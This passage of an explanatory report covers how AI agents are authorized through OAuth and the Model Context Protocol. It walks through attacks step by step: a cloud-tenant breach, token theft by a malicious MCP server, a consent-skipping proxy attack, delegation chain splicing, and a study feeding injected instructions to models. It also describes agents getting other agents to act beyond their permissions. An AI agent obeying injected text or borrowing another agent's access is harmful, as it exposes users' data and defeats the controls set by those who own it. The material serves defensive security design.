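Accounts differ on how many customers the attackers reached. The FBI writes that the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are organizations' separate areas within Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says this is the number of tenants where the group *attempted* to sign in. By 17 October, the security company Huntress had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000 tenants and successful sign-ins at more than 300. Huntress also noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested to it that a script was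 working from a list. If so, this part of the attack may not have needed a language model.

In one tenant, Huntress saw an application give itself the highest administrator role. The attackers also added new secrets valid until 2028. Intruders in the Drift and Vercel breaches found existing credentials, but here the application's permissions let the attackers create new ones. A list of a tenant's credentials from before the attack would therefore not have shown all the access an attacker could gain with the stolen one.

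This also made the intruders harder to remove. ConnectWise could disable its own applications' connections, but that did not cancel secrets the attackers had added elsewhere in a customer's tenant. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* notes that ConnectWise could not tell on its own what had happened in every tenant. Each customer had to check its own tenant for new secrets and changed permissions.

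## The Model Context Protocol's rules on which service may accept a token

The attackers in the ConnectWise case used stolen credentials at the service meant to accept them. A service can also wrongly accept a token issued for a different service. For example, a payroll system might accept the calendar token from Ana's assistant without checking the `aud` claim. The Model Context Protocol makes this mistake more likely because it lets an assistant connect to services it has never used before.

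An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools, such as one that finds a file, and an *MCP client* is the part of an AI application that calls them. The server may run on the user's computer or on the internet. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision dated 28 July 2026, contains the current rules for servers on the internet. It treats the MCP server as an OAuth resource server, so the MCP server checks tokens and an authorization server issues them.

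### From no token to a tool call

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user wants the board's quarterly slides from the company file store. The file store is an MCP server, and the assistant has never contacted it. If the user is Ana, the flow runs like this:

1. The assistant asks the file store for the slides without sending a token.
2. The file store refuses. Its reply tells the assistant where to find a document about the file store, and should also name the scope the assistant needs.
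3. The assistant reads the document, which lists the authorization servers the file store trusts. It picks one and looks up how to contact it.
4. The assistant identifies itself to the authorization server. It can use an ID that somebody registered beforehand, or the address of a web page that describes it. An older method, *dynamic client registration*, lets it register on the spot and receive a new ID.
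5. The assistant makes up a one-time secret and opens Ana's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a scrambled form of the secret and names the file store as the target.
6. Ana signs in and approves. Her browser returns to the assistant with an authorization code and usually the name of the authorization server that issued it. The assistant checks that name against the server it chose.
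7. The assistant sends the code and the original secret to the authorization server, names the file store again, and receives an access token.
8. The assistant repeats its first request with the token. The file store checks that the token is valid, that it is the token's audience and that the scope is sufficient, and then returns the slides.

A thief who intercepts the code in step 6 can't use it without the one-time secret. The name check in the same step stops an attacker who runs one authorization server from tricking the assistant into handing over a code issued by another.

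In steps 5 and 7, the assistant identifies the file store by putting its web address in the `resource` parameter, which comes from an OAuth extension, *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (RFC 8707). Clients should give the most specific address they can, since one host may run several MCP servers. An authorization server that supports the extension limits the token to that audience. In step 8, the file store compares the token's audience with its own address.

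The assistant first requests whatever scope the file store specified in step 2. If the file store specified none, the assistant requests every scope on the file store's published list, which is supposed to be minimal. When Ana later asks the assistant to edit the slides, the file store refuses again and specifies the writing scope. The assistant then goes back to the authorization server for a new token.

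Requesting scopes as they are needed is better than requesting them all at the start. But each new request also includes every scope the assistant asked for before, so that it doesn't lose any. Its permissions therefore tend to grow over time, and no step in the flow removes a permission when the task is over.

### When a server accepts a token issued for another

The `resource` parameter answers a particular threat. den.dev's *Update To MCP Authorization Spec* begins with someone who searches the web for an MCP server to manage travel plans and lands on a page that looks legitimate. Suppose Ana does this at work and the page belongs to an attacker. Without the parameter, the attack could go as follows:

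1. Ana adds the travel server to her assistant. The server's document names her employer's real authorization server as the one it trusts.
2. The assistant opens the real sign-in page, and Ana approves.
3. The authorization server issues a genuine token, which the assistant sends to the travel server.
4. The attacker presents this token to the company file store.
5. The file store confirms that the token came from the right authorization server and hasn't expired, and it returns Ana's files.

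The attacker can also influence the scope, because the assistant requests the scopes that a server lists when refusing access. Ana's only warning would be a consent page that mentions files when she expected travel bookings.

The assistant uses the parameter to name the travel server in its token request, so the token's audience is the travel server. The file store rejects the token because the file store is not the audience. The authorization server may also refuse to issue a token for an address it doesn't recognize.

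This protection requires both the assistant and the file store to follow the rules. The assistant must name the token's target, since the file store may otherwise have nothing to compare, and the file store must make the comparison for naming the target to have any effect. The assistant must also name the server it is really connected to, because an attacker who could get it to name the file store instead would receive a token that works there. The protection holds even if the travel server follows none of the rules.

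### When a server forwards the client's token

Many MCP servers sit in front of another service. A calendar MCP server, for example, may turn the assistant's tool calls into requests to an ordinary calendar service. The easiest way to build one is to have the assistant send a token for the calendar service and pass it along:

1. The assistant gets a token whose audience is the calendar service and sends it to the MCP server.
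2. The MCP server doesn't check the audience and forwards the token unchanged.
3. The calendar service finds its own name in the token and returns Ana's events.

In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts an assistant's token for another service, such as a calendar, and forwards it to that service. The requests work, which is probably why developers build servers this way. The Model Context Protocol security guide lists several risks. The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, because it can't necessarily read a token meant for another service. The calendar service's log may show the MCP server's requests as coming from the assistant, which makes a break-in harder to investigate. If the MCP server limits how many events a client may export, the client can avoid the limit by sending the same token directly to the calendar service. Someone with a stolen calendar token can also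 send it through the MCP server, which will fetch the data without checking where the token came from.

The guide connects this to the confused deputy, Hardy's term for a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The calendar service may trust the MCP server to have already checked the token, in which case neither checks it properly.

The protocol forbids this by stating that MCP servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens", meaning any that are not valid for the server's own resources. A calendar MCP server must therefore reject the token in step 1. The assistant has to send it a token that names the MCP server, and the MCP server has to use its own separate token for the calendar service. If a thief then steals the assistant's token, the calendar service will reject it, so the thief has to go through the MCP server and is subject to any limits it enforces.

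A drawback of the rule is that the MCP server now holds or obtains tokens for the calendar service on behalf of all its users, which puts it in much the same position as Composio. An intruder who can read its memory or storage may find those tokens, each with the correct audience for the calendar service. With passthrough, the server would not need to keep them. According to the guide, developers who only want a simple relay may still need to add controls later, and separate tokens make this easier.

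### When one approval covers a different client

Audience checks don't help with a second attack, in which every token involved goes to the service that should accept it. It concerns *MCP proxies*, servers that connect many MCP clients to one outside service. Suppose a proxy offers tools for Ana's project tracker. The tracker's authorization server doesn't let clients register themselves, so the proxy's developer registered it once, and the proxy uses that fixed client ID whichever assistant is asking. The security guide gives four conditions for the attack:

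- The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the tracker.
- The proxy lets MCP clients register themselves, and gives each a different ID.
- After a user's first approval, the tracker stores a cookie in the user's browser so that it doesn't have to ask again.
- The proxy doesn't ask the user to approve each client.

None of these is strange. The cookie saves people from approving the same application every morning, and self-registration lets a new assistant connect without paperwork. Together they allow the following:

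1. Ana connects her assistant to the tracker through the proxy and approves on the tracker's consent page. The tracker's cookie now records that she has approved the proxy.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends Ana a link that starts the authorization flow for this client.
4. Ana clicks, and the proxy sends her browser on to the tracker with the usual fixed ID.
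5. The tracker finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
6. The proxy finishes the flow by sending an authorization code to the attacker's return address.
7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token and uses the tracker as Ana.

Ana clicked one link and may have seen only a page flicker. The attacker never gets a token for the tracker. The stolen code yields a token for the proxy, which then uses its own access to Ana's tracker account on the attacker's behalf. This makes the proxy a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The one-time secret from the normal flow doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the flow and so knows the secret.

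The tracker can't fix this alone, because it receives the same client ID for Ana's assistant and for the attacker, and only the proxy can distinguish them. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires a proxy with a fixed client ID to get the user's consent for each dynamically registered client before forwarding the user to the outside service. In step 4, the proxy would show Ana a consent page for a client she had never heard of.

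The security guide requires that page to show the client's name, the scopes requested at the outside service and the return address. The proxy must check that the return address exactly matches the registered one. If it remembers Ana's approval in a cookie, it must tie the cookie to that client. Otherwise, a different client could use her earlier approval to skip the page, which would recreate the problem one step earlier.

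Ana can still approve the wrong client. An attacker who registers a client probably chooses its name, and has good reason to copy a familiar one. The return address is harder to fake, but few people would know what to look for in it. For an application on the user's own computer, the return address usually points back to that computer, so it doesn't identify the application.

### How the rules changed

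*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024 without requiring authentication for remote servers, because the protocol began as a way to connect tools on one computer. Later revisions gradually added rules.

| Revision | Main changes to authorization |
|---|---|
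| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | First OAuth rules, with no `resource` parameter |
| June 2025 | MCP servers become resource servers, clients must name the target, servers must check the audience |
| November 2025 | Clients can ask for further scopes as they need them, and can identify themselves with a web address |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server answered, dynamic client registration is deprecated |

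The March 2025 rules in Model Context Protocol (2025) already covered servers that connect clients to another service. Such a server was to issue its own token to the client and keep the other service's token to itself, which is not passthrough. But the rules included no instruction for clients to name the service a token was meant for, and their only advice to developers on the wider danger was to "consider security implications of token chaining".

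Three months later, clients had to start sending the `resource` parameter "to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens", according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) for June. The same revision added the security guide. The rule on audiences has stayed nearly the same since. The authorization changes in *Key Changes* (2025) for November mostly concern how clients find authorization servers, identify themselves and request scopes.

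The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol has clients check the authorization server's name in its reply. Dissanayaka presents this check as the main change, while the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists it as minor. The check only partly closes a real gap, because authorization servers *should* include their name but don't yet have to. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client continues without the check. The revision also forbids clients from reusing credentials from one authorization server at another.

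The protocol has deprecated dynamic client registration, which the proxy attack relies on, but its policy keeps deprecated features available for at least twelve months. The replacement makes impersonation somewhat harder because a client's ID is now a web address, and an attacker would need to control the page at that address. An attacker can still set up their own page, so a proxy should keep asking users to approve each client.

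### What the rules leave open

The first limit of the rules is that they make authorization optional, so a server that accepts requests from anybody can still be a valid MCP server. Servers that do use authorization over the web *should* follow the OAuth rules, which in internet standards is weaker than *must*.

The OAuth flow also doesn't apply to most local servers, which exchange messages directly with the AI application on the same computer. They typically take their credentials from environment variables. If Ana runs a GitHub MCP server on her laptop, she probably creates a GitHub token by hand and pastes it into a configuration file. The token's audience is GitHub, and it isn't bound to the MCP server, so any program that can read the file can use it. The intruders at Salesloft copied secrets from settings like these.

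Some authorization servers ignore the `resource` parameter. Under the security rules, the parameter limits a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send it anyway, in the hope that more authorization servers will support it. Until they do, Ana's file store may receive a token with no audience, or with an audience that covers all her employer's services. The file store must still reject such a token unless it can "otherwise verify" that the token was meant for it, but the rules don't specify how. If this check stops users from signing in, the developer will be tempted to turn it off.

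Scopes are also as coarse here as elsewhere in OAuth, so permission to read the board's slides most likely covers every other file Ana can open. A server may choose the required scope based on the details of a request, so the file store could require a special scope for a restricted folder. But its developer has to define that scope, and no standard scope covers only the file Ana asked for.

Dissanayaka also points out that Ana consents only once, while the assistant may make hundreds of calls afterwards, including some she never anticipated. If the assistant follows instructions injected into a document in the file store, it will send a valid token with sufficient scope to the right server, so every check in the flow will succeed.

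### What researchers found on deployed servers

Zhou and colleagues measured how MCP servers on the internet handle authentication. They took 28,715 candidates from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and sent each an MCP greeting. They counted the 7,973 that answered correctly as live servers. In a random sample of 100 of these, only one was not a real MCP server. The paper is from May 2026, so it describes servers built under earlier revisions of the protocol.

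| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, so the first row is less alarming than it looks. But one was connected to a company's customer database, and anyone who could connect to that server could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

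A smaller study from August, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found that 380 of the 414 servers it audited, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. Most of these were open or used fixed tokens, some of which were predictable or empty. The share without OAuth in Zhou and colleagues' sample was about 70%. The two groups of servers differ, so the higher share doesn't mean that practice got worse over the summer. *Exposed by Design* also counted 687 tools that let anyone run commands on the server's machine. An attacker who finds one of these tools doesn't need a token, and may find tokens stored on the machine.

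It is much harder to say how many servers check the audience, because Zhou and colleagues tested OAuth servers for nine types of flaw and a missing audience check was not among them. A fixed key has no audience claim to compare, so at most the 30% of servers in their study that used OAuth could have been following the MCP rule in full. A fixed key that works at only one server is limited to that server anyway, but it has the other weaknesses of shared keys.

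The study has more to offer on the proxy attack. The researchers tested 119 OAuth servers by hand and with a tool that altered requests, and found at least one flaw in every one of them. Several of the conditions for the attack were common:

- 81 of the 119 connected users to an outside service, and such servers typically have an ID that somebody registered there in advance.
- 114 let an anonymous client register any return address it liked.
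- 72 did not show users the return address before they approved.

The researchers did not report how often the outside services skipped their consent page because of a cookie, so the number of servers open to the complete attack is unknown. They also found a similar weakness in seven servers, which stored the client's return address in a value passed through the user's browser and did not detect changes to it. An attacker could change the address to redirect the authorization code, without registering a client.

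The 119 servers are not representative of MCP servers in general. The researchers looked only at servers that offered dynamic client registration, because they could not test the others automatically. They then excluded 316 more because strict company access controls kept them out, and those were presumably among the better protected. The finding that every server had a flaw also depends heavily on counting open registration as a flaw. A server that lets unknown clients register will often accept unknown return addresses too. That is tolerable if the user sees the address and has to approve it, so the more worrying result is that 72 servers hid the address.

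Zhou and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and colleagues, which found that after sign-in, MCP servers commonly reuse a stored authorization for later tool calls without checking who is making each call. On such a server, someone else's request can run with Ana's access even if her token was issued and checked as the rules require.

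## Token exchange along a chain of agents

The Model Context Protocol forbids a calendar server from forwarding the token an assistant sends it, so the server needs a separate token for the service behind it. The same problem arises each time one agent passes work to another. RFC 8693 (Jones et al., January 2020) defines OAuth's standard solution, token exchange, in which the agent swaps its token for a new one. How much the next agent can do depends on what the authorization server puts in that new token.

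### One request through two agents

Suppose Ana asks agent A, her employer's AI assistant, for a briefing before she meets a customer. A delegates the research to agent B, which specializes in customers, and B reads documents in the company file store. Ana has allowed A to read and write her files and to read her mail.

1. At 9:00 Ana opens the assistant in her employer's web portal. The portal sends A token 1, which the authorization server issued for use at A.
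2. A submits token 1 to the authorization server as the *subject token*, which represents the person the work is for. It adds an *actor token* that represents A itself, and asks for a token that can read files and has B as its audience.
3. The server checks both tokens, applies its policy and issues token 2. A sends this to B along with the research request.
4. B makes an exchange of its own, with token 2 as the subject token, a token for B as the actor token, and the file store as the audience. It receives token 3.
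5. B sends token 3 to the file store, which checks it and returns the documents.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent by | The portal, to A | A, to B | B, to the file store |
| Subject (`sub`) | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Actor (`act`) | None | A | B, with A nested inside |
| Audience (`aud`) | A | B | The file store |
| Scope | `files.read`, `files.write`, `mail.read` | `files.read` | `files.read` |
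| Expires (`exp`) | 10:00 | 9:15 | 9:05 |

Ana remains the subject throughout, so the file store can refuse requests for documents that she couldn't open herself. It can also apply a rule to B, the current actor. B can't use token 3 to overwrite files, even if a fault makes it try.

The authorization server doesn't have to issue tokens like these, because Jones and colleagues leave it to the server's policy whether the new token names an actor. An exchange doesn't invalidate the old token, so all three tokens work at 9:01.

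### Which permissions the new token may contain

B's own policy allows it to read files and customer records. The authorization server therefore has two lists to consider when it issues token 2:

- A holds S = {`files.read`, `files.write`, `mail.read`}.
- B's policy allows P = {`files.read`, `crm.read`}.

The safe rule is that the new scope must lie within the intersection of the two, S ∩ P, and that the new token must expire no later than the old one. Here the intersection is {`files.read`}. A server that looks at only one list, or merges them, gets a different result:

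| What the server does | Scope of B's token | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copies A's scope | `files.read`, `files.write`, `mail.read` | B can write files and read mail, which its policy doesn't allow |
| Follows B's policy alone | `files.read`, `crm.read` | B can read customer records for Ana, who never approved that |
| Merges the two lists | All four permissions | Both of the above |
| Takes the intersection | `files.read` | Nothing, if reading files is enough for the task |

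The mistake in the second row is easy to make because B is a legitimate agent that reads customer records every day. If the customer database checks only the scope, Ana can get records through B that she couldn't open herself. The harm is smaller if the database also checks Ana's own permissions, because B can then fetch only records she is entitled to see.

The rule works for a chain of any length. Let S₀ be the scope Ana approved, Pᵢ the policy of the i-th recipient and Sᵢ the scope of the token it gets. If every exchange keeps Sᵢ within Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Pᵢ, then after n exchanges Sₙ lies within S₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ. The last agent has no permission that Ana didn't approve, and none that any recipient's policy forbids. If one exchange breaks the rule, all later tokens lose this guarantee. Once B's token contains `crm.read`, a later server that follows the rule can still pass that permission on, because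 it is in the scope of the token being exchanged.

Similarly, the limit on expiry prevents an agent from using exchanges to extend its access over time. Without it, an agent could exchange its token at 9:55 for one that lasts until 10:55, exchange that one shortly before it expires, and keep using Ana's approval all day. The limit also helps when somebody cancels token 1, because tokens 2 and 3 will soon expire even if nobody traces them.

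Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites an analysis by Vladyslav Parakhin in which the number of unauthorized operations after a revocation grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. Even with only five minutes left on its token, an agent that makes ten calls a second can make 3,000 unauthorized calls. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of operations between checks, so that a fast agent can perform no more unauthorized operations than a slow one. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a change of permissions in a long-running chain has to interrupt agents that are already working, so checking permissions only at the start of the task isn't enough.

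Narrowing access may also leave Ana's briefing thin, since it would lack the customer records. If the task needs them, A can ask her to approve `crm.read`. Her approval adds it to S, so the next exchange can include it. Otherwise, B should report what it couldn't read. Tallam gives the example of a financial review in which one agent has no access to a restricted memo about possible liabilities. The analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but presenting it as complete would be misleading.

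Computing the intersection is also harder than the example suggests, because scopes are only names. One service may use `files` for full access to files, while another uses `files.read` for reading them. A server that only compares the names will find no overlap, even though `files` includes permission to read. Someone has to configure the server with a list of which scopes include which others.

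### What the standard requires

RFC 8693 doesn't require any of this narrowing. Jones and colleagues write that the new token "might be" more narrowly scoped for the next service, and that the old token's expiry may influence the new one's. They suggest restricting the token's scope and lifetime to protect against abuse. An authorization server can still comply with the standard if it gives B `crm.read`, or a token that lasts until midnight. Hardt's rules for refresh tokens are stricter, since a refresh can never add a permission.

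Token exchange does not require the new token's scope to be a subset of the old one's, because it also has to handle tokens from other organizations and in other formats, such as a signed statement of who somebody is. Such a statement may contain no scopes, and a subset rule would then allow the new token none. Jones and colleagues therefore define the request and the response, and leave the trust between the parties to whoever deploys the system.

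A buyer therefore learns little about the safety of a chain of agents from seeing "supports RFC 8693" on a product page. To find out more, a company can submit a token with A's three permissions, request `crm.read` for B, and check whether the new token includes that permission. It can then repeat the test a minute before the old token expires and compare the two tokens' expiry times.

### When the second agent uses its own access

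Even a strict authorization server limits B only while B uses the token that came from Ana. B probably also has a service account for its regular work. If A asks B in ordinary language to look up a customer's payment history, B can use its own account without a token exchange, and the customer database may receive no information that Ana was involved.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent to act for it. This works only if the second agent treats the request as properly authorized. In a variant, the first agent configures and launches a new agent that has the missing permission.

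B is then like Hardy's compiler in that it has authority from two sources and a request that doesn't specify which to use. B can avoid this problem by using Ana's token for everything it does on her behalf, and its own account only for its own tasks. An authorization server can't enforce this by itself, because it can detect only the token exchanges that agents request from it.

### The nested history and the splicing objection

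The `act` claim in token 3 names B and contains another `act` claim that names A. Each additional agent would add a layer, with the earliest agent in the innermost one. Under Section 4.1 of the standard, the file store must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor, B, when deciding on access. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the file store can record that A was involved but can't refuse the request for that reason.

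The number of layers is not a reliable count of agents. On the mailing list of the OAuth working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, a developer reported that the same agent appears twice if it exchanges a token twice, for example once to change the audience and again to reduce the scope.

A more serious objection reached the list in February 2026. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* points out that the authorization server checks the subject token and the actor token separately. The standard doesn't require it to check that the two belong to the same piece of work. Suppose Ben's payroll requests go through another agent to agent N, which has never worked for Ana, and that an attacker controls A:

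1. A keeps token 2, a genuine token with Ana as the subject and A as the actor.
2. A gets a genuine credential for N. It may find one in a shared log, or the attacker may control N as well.
3. A submits token 2 as the subject token and N's credential as the actor token.
4. The server finds both valid and issues a signed token, according to which N is acting for Ana after receiving the work from A.

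The write-up calls this *chain splicing*, because it joins steps from two real chains into a sequence that never happened. The token's signature is genuine, so the file store has no obvious reason to refuse it.

The attacker can't edit an existing `act` claim without breaking the signature, so they have to make a new exchange in which A really does pass Ana's authority to N, or to someone with N's credential. The fault is that nobody checked whether A was allowed to do so. What the attacker gains depends heavily on the scope rule. If the server grants only the scopes that both A's token and N's policy allow, N's token can't permit more than `files.read`, which A's token already allowed. If the server follows N's policy alone, the attacker might get into the payroll system in Ana's name.

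Section 4.1 only partly solves this problem. It requires services to ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, so a service that complies won't be misled by A's place in the history. But the false combination here is Ana as the subject with N as the *current* actor, and the file store is supposed to consider both.

Under the standard, earlier actors are only informational. The write-up argues that they still matter because auditors rely on logs, and because some systems check how many steps separate an agent from a person, or whether a person was involved at all. The concern about logs is fair, since an investigator could blame N for something A did. But a system that uses the earlier actors to grant access is already breaking the standard's rule.

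There is less evidence that anyone could carry out the attack on a real system. The write-up lists five conditions that must all hold for the attack to work, including a compromised agent with access to several chains. Its analysis is based on the text of the standard, with no reported test on a running server, and its author disclosed using Claude and Gemini for it. The write-up cites as a precedent a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID, in which a service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer's tenant they came from. That flaw shows that weak checks on actor tokens can be very serious, but it involved a missing check on individual tokens, whereas splicing combines two tokens that both pass their checks.

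The first person to reply on the list agreed there was a gap but doubted one proposed remedy, a stricter use of the `may_act` claim. That claim would have to name every agent allowed to act for Ana. Agents often find helpers while they work, so the claim could be very long and still omit the one needed. The person suggested comparing the subject token's audience with the actor instead. Under that check, an exchange of Token 2 with N as the actor would fail because the token is meant for B.

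The person who raised the objection answered that this check could move the attack one step earlier. A could first ask the server for a token with N as its audience. If the server issues it without checking whether A may pass Ana's work to N, the second exchange will succeed. So the server has to decide whether to allow N when A first asks, and might have to ask Ana. Another participant thought a matching audience would never be enough, because whether to allow an exchange is a judgement about risk, and the server needs to know what the exchange is for. Those who replied mostly agreed that the authorization server must decide, and that RFC 8693 gives it too little to base that decision on. Checking every step also means the server has to be reachable every time one agent hands work to another.

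### Exchanging tokens between organizations

So far one authorization server has issued every token. If B belongs to a supplier with an authorization server of its own, the supplier's services have no reason to accept a token from Ana's employer. The IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (2026) adds a way to cross that boundary:

1. A makes a token exchange at the employer's authorization server and names the supplier's authorization server as the target.
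2. The employer's server returns a signed *authorization grant*, a statement about Ana and what A may do for her.
3. A presents the grant to the supplier's server.
4. The supplier's server checks the signature, applies its own policy and issues an access token for the supplier's services.

The agent repeats the process from the second organization to reach a third. Bing (2026), commenting on the draft, calls this "recursive single-hop" and suggests stating more clearly that it doesn't cover whole chains. The distinction matters because the third organization's server can check the second organization's signature, but has to trust the second's account of what happened at the first.

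The two servers may also use different names for the same permission or user. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) says the chaining draft lets servers add, change or remove claims at the boundary but doesn't define the format of the result. Suppose the employer's `files.read` becomes `documents.view` at the supplier. If `documents.view` also covers folders that other customers share with the supplier, A's access has grown even though both servers worked as configured. Ana may also have a different username at the supplier, and matching her to the wrong account would give A somebody else's data. In a security review of the chaining draft, Hallam-Baker (2026) raises the case of a user with two identifiers.

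The draft is far along in the process of becoming a standard. The IESG, the steering group that approves IETF standards, asked for final comments by 11 May on publishing it as a Proposed Standard (IESG, 2026). Hallam-Baker reviewed version 15 on 24 June and gave it the result "Has issues". The document has since reached version 17 and was still a draft in July.

### A signed record of every step

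Liu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta propose keeping the `act` claim and adding a second claim, `delegation_chain`, a list with one record for each time an agent passes work on. The record for A and B would contain both agents' identifiers and the time. It could also include the scope, a more detailed policy, a short task description and a reference to Ana's original approval.

The authorization server must sign every delegation record, and the agent that passes on the work should sign it too. With both signatures, a compromised server can't forge a delegation without the agent's key, and the agent can't later deny a delegation it made. In RFC 8693, by contrast, only the server records who delegated to whom.

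The draft also requires B's scope to be equal to or narrower than A's, including when the work crosses into another organization. This is only part of the safe rule. The draft lists seven checks for the authorization server to make before it issues a token, but none of them compares the scope with B's own policy or the new expiry with the old. The draft does recommend token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes, which in practice would limit most of the damage from not comparing expiries.

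A third addition lets the server pause an exchange and ask the user. Ana would see a page that identifies B and shows what A wants to pass on. The server should ask her when an agent is new to her, when the task is risky, or when the task crosses into another organization without an agreement that covers it. It can skip the question if she has given a standing approval, such as one for any agent in a particular company's inventory system.

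This would help against splicing more than the signatures would. An attacker who controls A can name N as the next agent and sign the record with A's genuine key, and the server will add its signature if its checks pass. The record would be accurate, but N would still have Ana's authority. Ana might stop the attack if the page asked her about a payroll agent she had never used.

At the end of the chain, the file store must check every server signature and confirm that no step widened the scope. It may be unable to confirm this, because the scope is optional in each record and the draft's simplest configuration leaves it out. The file store then has only the final token's scope, with nothing to compare it with, so it has to trust the authorization server. The detailed policies can be just as hard to check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no practical way to decide whether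 one complex policy is narrower than another, and they let the recipient rely on the server's signature in that case.

The first version also contains mistakes. Its records run from newest to oldest, but the rule for checking that they connect compares the wrong ends. For a chain from A to B to C, it requires A and C to be the same agent, so a file store that followed it literally would reject the draft's own two-step example. The example itself is also wrong, because B gives C a policy that allows an inventory check, while A's policy for B, as written, allows only shopping cart operations. Both mistakes are easy to correct. A larger inconsistency concerns chains across organizations. In one passage, the recipient checks each record with the key of the server that issued it, but in another, the receiving organization's server signs the earlier records again, so the recipient once more has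 to trust that one server for the whole history.

Longer chains also make tokens larger. Each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so the recommended maximum of five steps would add as much as 5 KB, and many web proxies reject request headers over 8 KB. The authorization server can instead store the history and put only a reference in the token, but looking up the history then requires another request. The draft covers only straight chains and leaves for later the case in which two agents pass work to the same third agent.

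If A withdraws its delegation to B, every token derived from that delegation must count as invalid. The draft requires systems to enforce this in at least one of three ways: short token lifetimes, a query to the issuing server, or notifications between servers. According to the draft, many systems that span organizations will probably rely on short lifetimes and notifications, so a cancelled token could still work for several minutes.

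The draft is an individual proposal, and as of July 2026 the working group had not adopted it. Liu and colleagues published its only version on 7 June, and it expires on 8 December unless they replace it. It also has competition from at least three other drafts:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to disclose and verify a history, since RFC 8693 has no common rules for doing so.
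- The IETF's *OAuth Actor Receipts* (2026) keeps the nested `act` claim as the main record and adds a receipt for each step. It builds on the profile by McGuinness for using that claim consistently.
- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, has the agents themselves sign the steps. This too is an individual draft, from 4 July.

A company that adopts one of these now may find that its partners have chosen another.

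### Evidence from running systems

There is little public evidence of token exchange failing between real agents. The intruders who stole tokens from Drift and Composio could use them directly, without exploiting a faulty exchange. The closest evidence is a short account by Tallam, who works at Kamiwaza AI, of three faults that engineers found and fixed on an unnamed company AI platform, none of which involved an attacker.

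The first fault was in a gateway that was supposed to tie each user's session to one workspace. When this failed, the gateway silently fell back to a general sign-in, and the user's later requests reached resources outside the workspace. The second fault was in the interface for entering a workspace, which reported success even though the session had not been tied to the workspace, so users wrongly believed they were isolated. The third fault was that the platform checked the credentials of its add-on agents but had no proof that the containers, the software packages in which the agents ran, were genuine.

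None of these is a token exchange, but an authorization server could easily make the same mistake as in the first. When it can't look up B's policy, it might issue a token with A's full scope so that the work can continue. The engineers fixed the gateway by making the request fail, and an authorization server should do the same.

The three cases are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The first two began with a session that failed to attach to a workspace, so they may be the same fault in two places. Tallam writes that in all three somebody operated with more authority than intended, but the account of the third describes only what an unverified container could have done. Tallam also cautions that three cases from one system don't prove the paper's model. The cases show that access can widen through ordinary error handling, but not how often this happens.

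Tallam also summarizes a report by Saikat Maiti on nine agents that ran in a healthcare company's live systems for 90 days, with separate proxies handling their credentials. Automated security tests found four high-severity problems, but Tallam doesn't say in the summary whether any of them involved one agent passing authority to another.

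## Proposals that limit permission to a single task

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Ben the agenda for Thursday's meeting. The assistant needs a token with the scope `mail.send`, which also lets it send any number of other messages to anyone until the token expires.

Correct audience checks and token exchanges don't close this gap. The mail service's audience check succeeds because the token was issued for the mail service. If the assistant hands the job to a mail agent through a careful token exchange, the new token still contains `mail.send` because the job requires it. If injected text then causes the mail agent to send a price list to a competitor, the request arrives with a valid token and sufficient scope.

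*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a client include details of a particular transaction when it asks for permission. Somebody still has to turn Ana's sentence into those details, and Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known in advance. For example, the amount in "Pay a quarter of my card balance" is unknown until the card company reports the balance.

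### What narrower permission prevents

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how much a task-sized permission helps once someone has worked out the right limits. Five small language models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and read material that contained a malicious instruction. Hagverdiyev recorded each model's next request and submitted it unchanged under a broad token and under three other kinds of authorization that allowed only the actions and resources the task needed.

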